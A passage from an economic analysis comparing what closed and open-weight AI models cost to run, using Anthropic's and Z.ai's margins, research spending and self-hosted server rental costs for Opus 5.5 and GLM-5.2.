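**Closed labs use the difference between price and serving cost to help pay for new models.** Sacra reports that Anthropic's operating costs, including research, training and staff, were $1.03 for every dollar of sales in the third quarter of 2026, or about $0.92 without some $2 billion of donation-matching charges. By that measure, the margin-free cost of Opus 5.5 is close to its list price.

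A consistent comparison also adds research costs to the open side. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai's gross margin was 26.4%, and its gross profit covered about an eighth of its research spending. For each dollar of sales, it therefore spent $0.74 on providing the service and about $2.11 on research. The reference task, priced at $0.84 on GLM-5.2, would cost about $2.40 with both included, compared with $1.40 to $1.60 for Opus 5.5.

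Z.ai's sales are much smaller than Anthropic's, so each task carries a larger share of its research cost. This doesn't mean that Z.ai develops models less efficiently, and the figure will fall quickly if sales keep growing. But accepting the objection makes open-weight models look more expensive, not less. Running cost excludes research on both sides because one more task adds nothing to research spending.

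**Anyone can run an open-weight model at cost**, which is the best argument against treating the two margins alike. A user can avoid the open seller's margin by renting a server, but can't avoid Anthropic's. For that user, the relevant comparison is the closed model's price against the open model's cost. On a rented eight-chip server at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the reference task on GLM-5.2 costs $0.20 if the server is 70% busy. The same task on Opus 5.5 is priced at $1.56, which is 7.8 times that cost and 1.9 times the price of GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's list rates.

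The advantage nearly disappears if the server is only 10% busy. At late November's rent of $9.52 for a B200, the ratio is 3.3 even when the server is 70% busy. Self-hosting is also harder with larger models such as Kimi K3, which doesn't fit on one eight-chip server without compression. GLM-5.2 fails more often than Opus 5.5, so the ratio is lower per successful task.

The price ratio of 2.8 is a worse estimate of the flagship pair's cost ratio than any number between 0.4 and 1.7, the range that plausible margins produce. Leaving the margins in is the same as setting the multiplier to 1, which assumes that both sellers have equal margins. The accounts and price cuts give good reason to doubt that for flagships. Nobody outside Anthropic knows its API margin, though, and the range doesn't settle which model costs more to run.
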